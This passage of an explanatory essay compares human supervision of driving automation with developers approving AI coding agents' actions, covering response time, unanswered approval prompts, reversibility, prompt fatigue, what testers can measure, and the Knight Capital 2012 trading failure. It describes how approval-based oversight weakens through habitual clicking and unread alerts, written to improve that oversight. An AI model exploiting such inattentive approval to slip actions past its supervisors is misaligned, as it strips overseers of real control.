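Extra warning time has a drawback in cars too. Liang and colleagues reviewed studies that suggest warning drivers 5 to 15 seconds before the automation reaches its limits. A much earlier warning may seem like a false alarm, because the driver can't yet see anything wrong.

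### What happens if nobody responds

If a developer leaves an approval prompt unanswered, the command does not run, and the worst result is usually a delay.

If the driver of a car travelling at 74.7 mph does not respond, the car has to keep driving or bring itself to a stop, and a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard. Under Regulation 171, the car may wait until the driver has looked away for 18 seconds before starting its emergency response. That response depends on at least some of the car's own sensors and controls, so it may not help if those caused the problem.

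Software loses its advantage over driving when approval is automatic, as in Claude Code's bypass mode. Other software never requires approval for individual actions. For example, GitLab's service kept running while its backups were failing, without needing anyone's approval to continue.

### Undoing a mistake

A fatal crash is irreversible, and a driver may have only seconds to correct a small drift within the lane.

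Developers can often restore an earlier version of their code, which limits the harm from a missed error if someone notices it and the earlier version still exists. GitLab could recover only a six-hour-old copy of its database. Restoring files also does not make a stolen password secret again or remove a malicious package from computers that have already run it.

Problems can go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August. The important question for a tester is therefore how long an error can go unnoticed before it becomes permanent. A bug in an unreleased product may stay fixable for months, but a command that publishes customer data is irreversible as soon as it runs.

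### Counting decisions

Drivers and developers can both receive prompts often enough to respond out of habit. The IIHS volunteers received a reminder about every three miles, which is 20 an hour at 60 mph. Some of Anthropic's testers saw more than 50 prompts in a session, though the two figures are not directly comparable.

Drivers also intervene without an alert. Wang and Zhou's data contain 16,446 takeovers in 2,585 drives, or about six per drive. Many had ordinary causes, such as a turn or a red light. In 65.6 percent of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the automation switched off.

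The bigger difference is that an approval prompt points to a specific action, whereas a driver often has to recognize without a prompt that a decision is needed. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 safety-critical cases in which the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97, that vehicle was visible on video but was missing from the car's recorded signals, appeared in them late, or did not match them. The recordings do not show why, but if the car had lost track of the vehicle, it had little basis for warning the driver about it.

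A developer is in a similar position when an agent writes faulty code using only approved commands. No prompt marks the faulty line.

### What a tester can observe

In a car, cameras can record where the driver is looking, and sensors can record what her hands and feet do. A coding tool can easily record what the user clicked and how long the prompt had been open. A user who approves a long command after half a second cannot have read it. A delay of 40 seconds is harder to interpret, because the user could have been reading the command or answering the phone.

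Better equipment would narrow this difference, since Dissanayake and colleagues recorded programmers' gaze in the laboratory. But in both settings, a record of gaze does not show whether the operator has understood what she sees.

Software's more useful advantage for testers is that a seeded test can be harmless, as Anthropic's was, so developers can run one during ordinary work, as airports do. Carmakers can't do the same on public roads because a false hazard could cause a real crash.

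### Changes after the test

A result applies only to the version tested. Carmakers used to change their products mainly by launching new models, but many now send updates to cars already on the road. Volvo did so twice during the IIHS study, and IIHS's ratings of Tesla's systems cover only software from before the recall.

AI products also change soon after a test. Anthropic was already replacing most approval prompts with auto mode for many users by the time it published its experiment on them. A new model could make different mistakes while the prompt looks the same.

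These examples do not show whether cars or AI products change more often. Developers of either should repeat the test after an update that changes what the operator sees, how often she has to act, or which errors reach her.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The failure of a trading system at Knight Capital in 2012 shows how little time software can leave for a human response. Knight was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

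Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg afterward.

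Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". These emails arrived, unlike GitLab's failed backup alerts, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them, and it lost more than $460 million.

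Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened, so inattention alone does not explain the failure. They could not quickly tell where the position came from. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, issued no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system.

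While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. The earlier version contained the fault, although restoring an earlier version is normally a sensible way to recover.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the $6.65 billion in unwanted positions had built up at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second, too fast for any person to respond. The staff did have 89 minutes between the first email and the opening of the market, which was ample time to find the fault if anyone had been expected to read the emails.

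The SEC concluded that either a second person checking the installation or a procedure for monitoring the emails could have prevented the incident. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

### Which differences remain

Knight's router was software, but it had more in common with a moving car than with an agent waiting at a prompt.

| Point | Car at speed | Agent awaiting approval | Knight's router |
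|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Seconds | No fixed deadline | 89 minutes before trading, then losses within seconds |
| No response | Car continues or stops itself | Action waits | Orders continued |
| Recovery | Injury may be permanent | Often possible | Trades stood, and one repair added to them |
| Decisions | Frequent reminders, some unannounced hazards | One for each prompt | 97 unread emails, then whether to disconnect |
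| What observers can measure | Gaze, hands and pedals | Clicks and delays | Emails, orders and positions |
| Changes after testing | Software updates | New models and settings | Old function altered in 2005 and not retested |

Driving still differs from software in two ways. A car at speed always needs time and distance to stop, whatever its software does, and restoring a backup cannot undo a serious injury. Software that controls a machine can also cause physical harm, but an agent editing code in a sandbox cannot injure anyone directly.

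How a company sets up its software affects how long a supervisor has to respond, what happens if they don't, and whether the damage can be undone. The company can make an agent wait for approval, limit what it can reach, and keep copies of everything it changes. If the same agent can spend money or publish data without approval, its supervisor may have less time than a driver does. The company also chooses how many prompts the supervisor receives. How much testers can observe in each field depends partly on their equipment, and there is too little evidence to say whether cars or AI products change less after a test.
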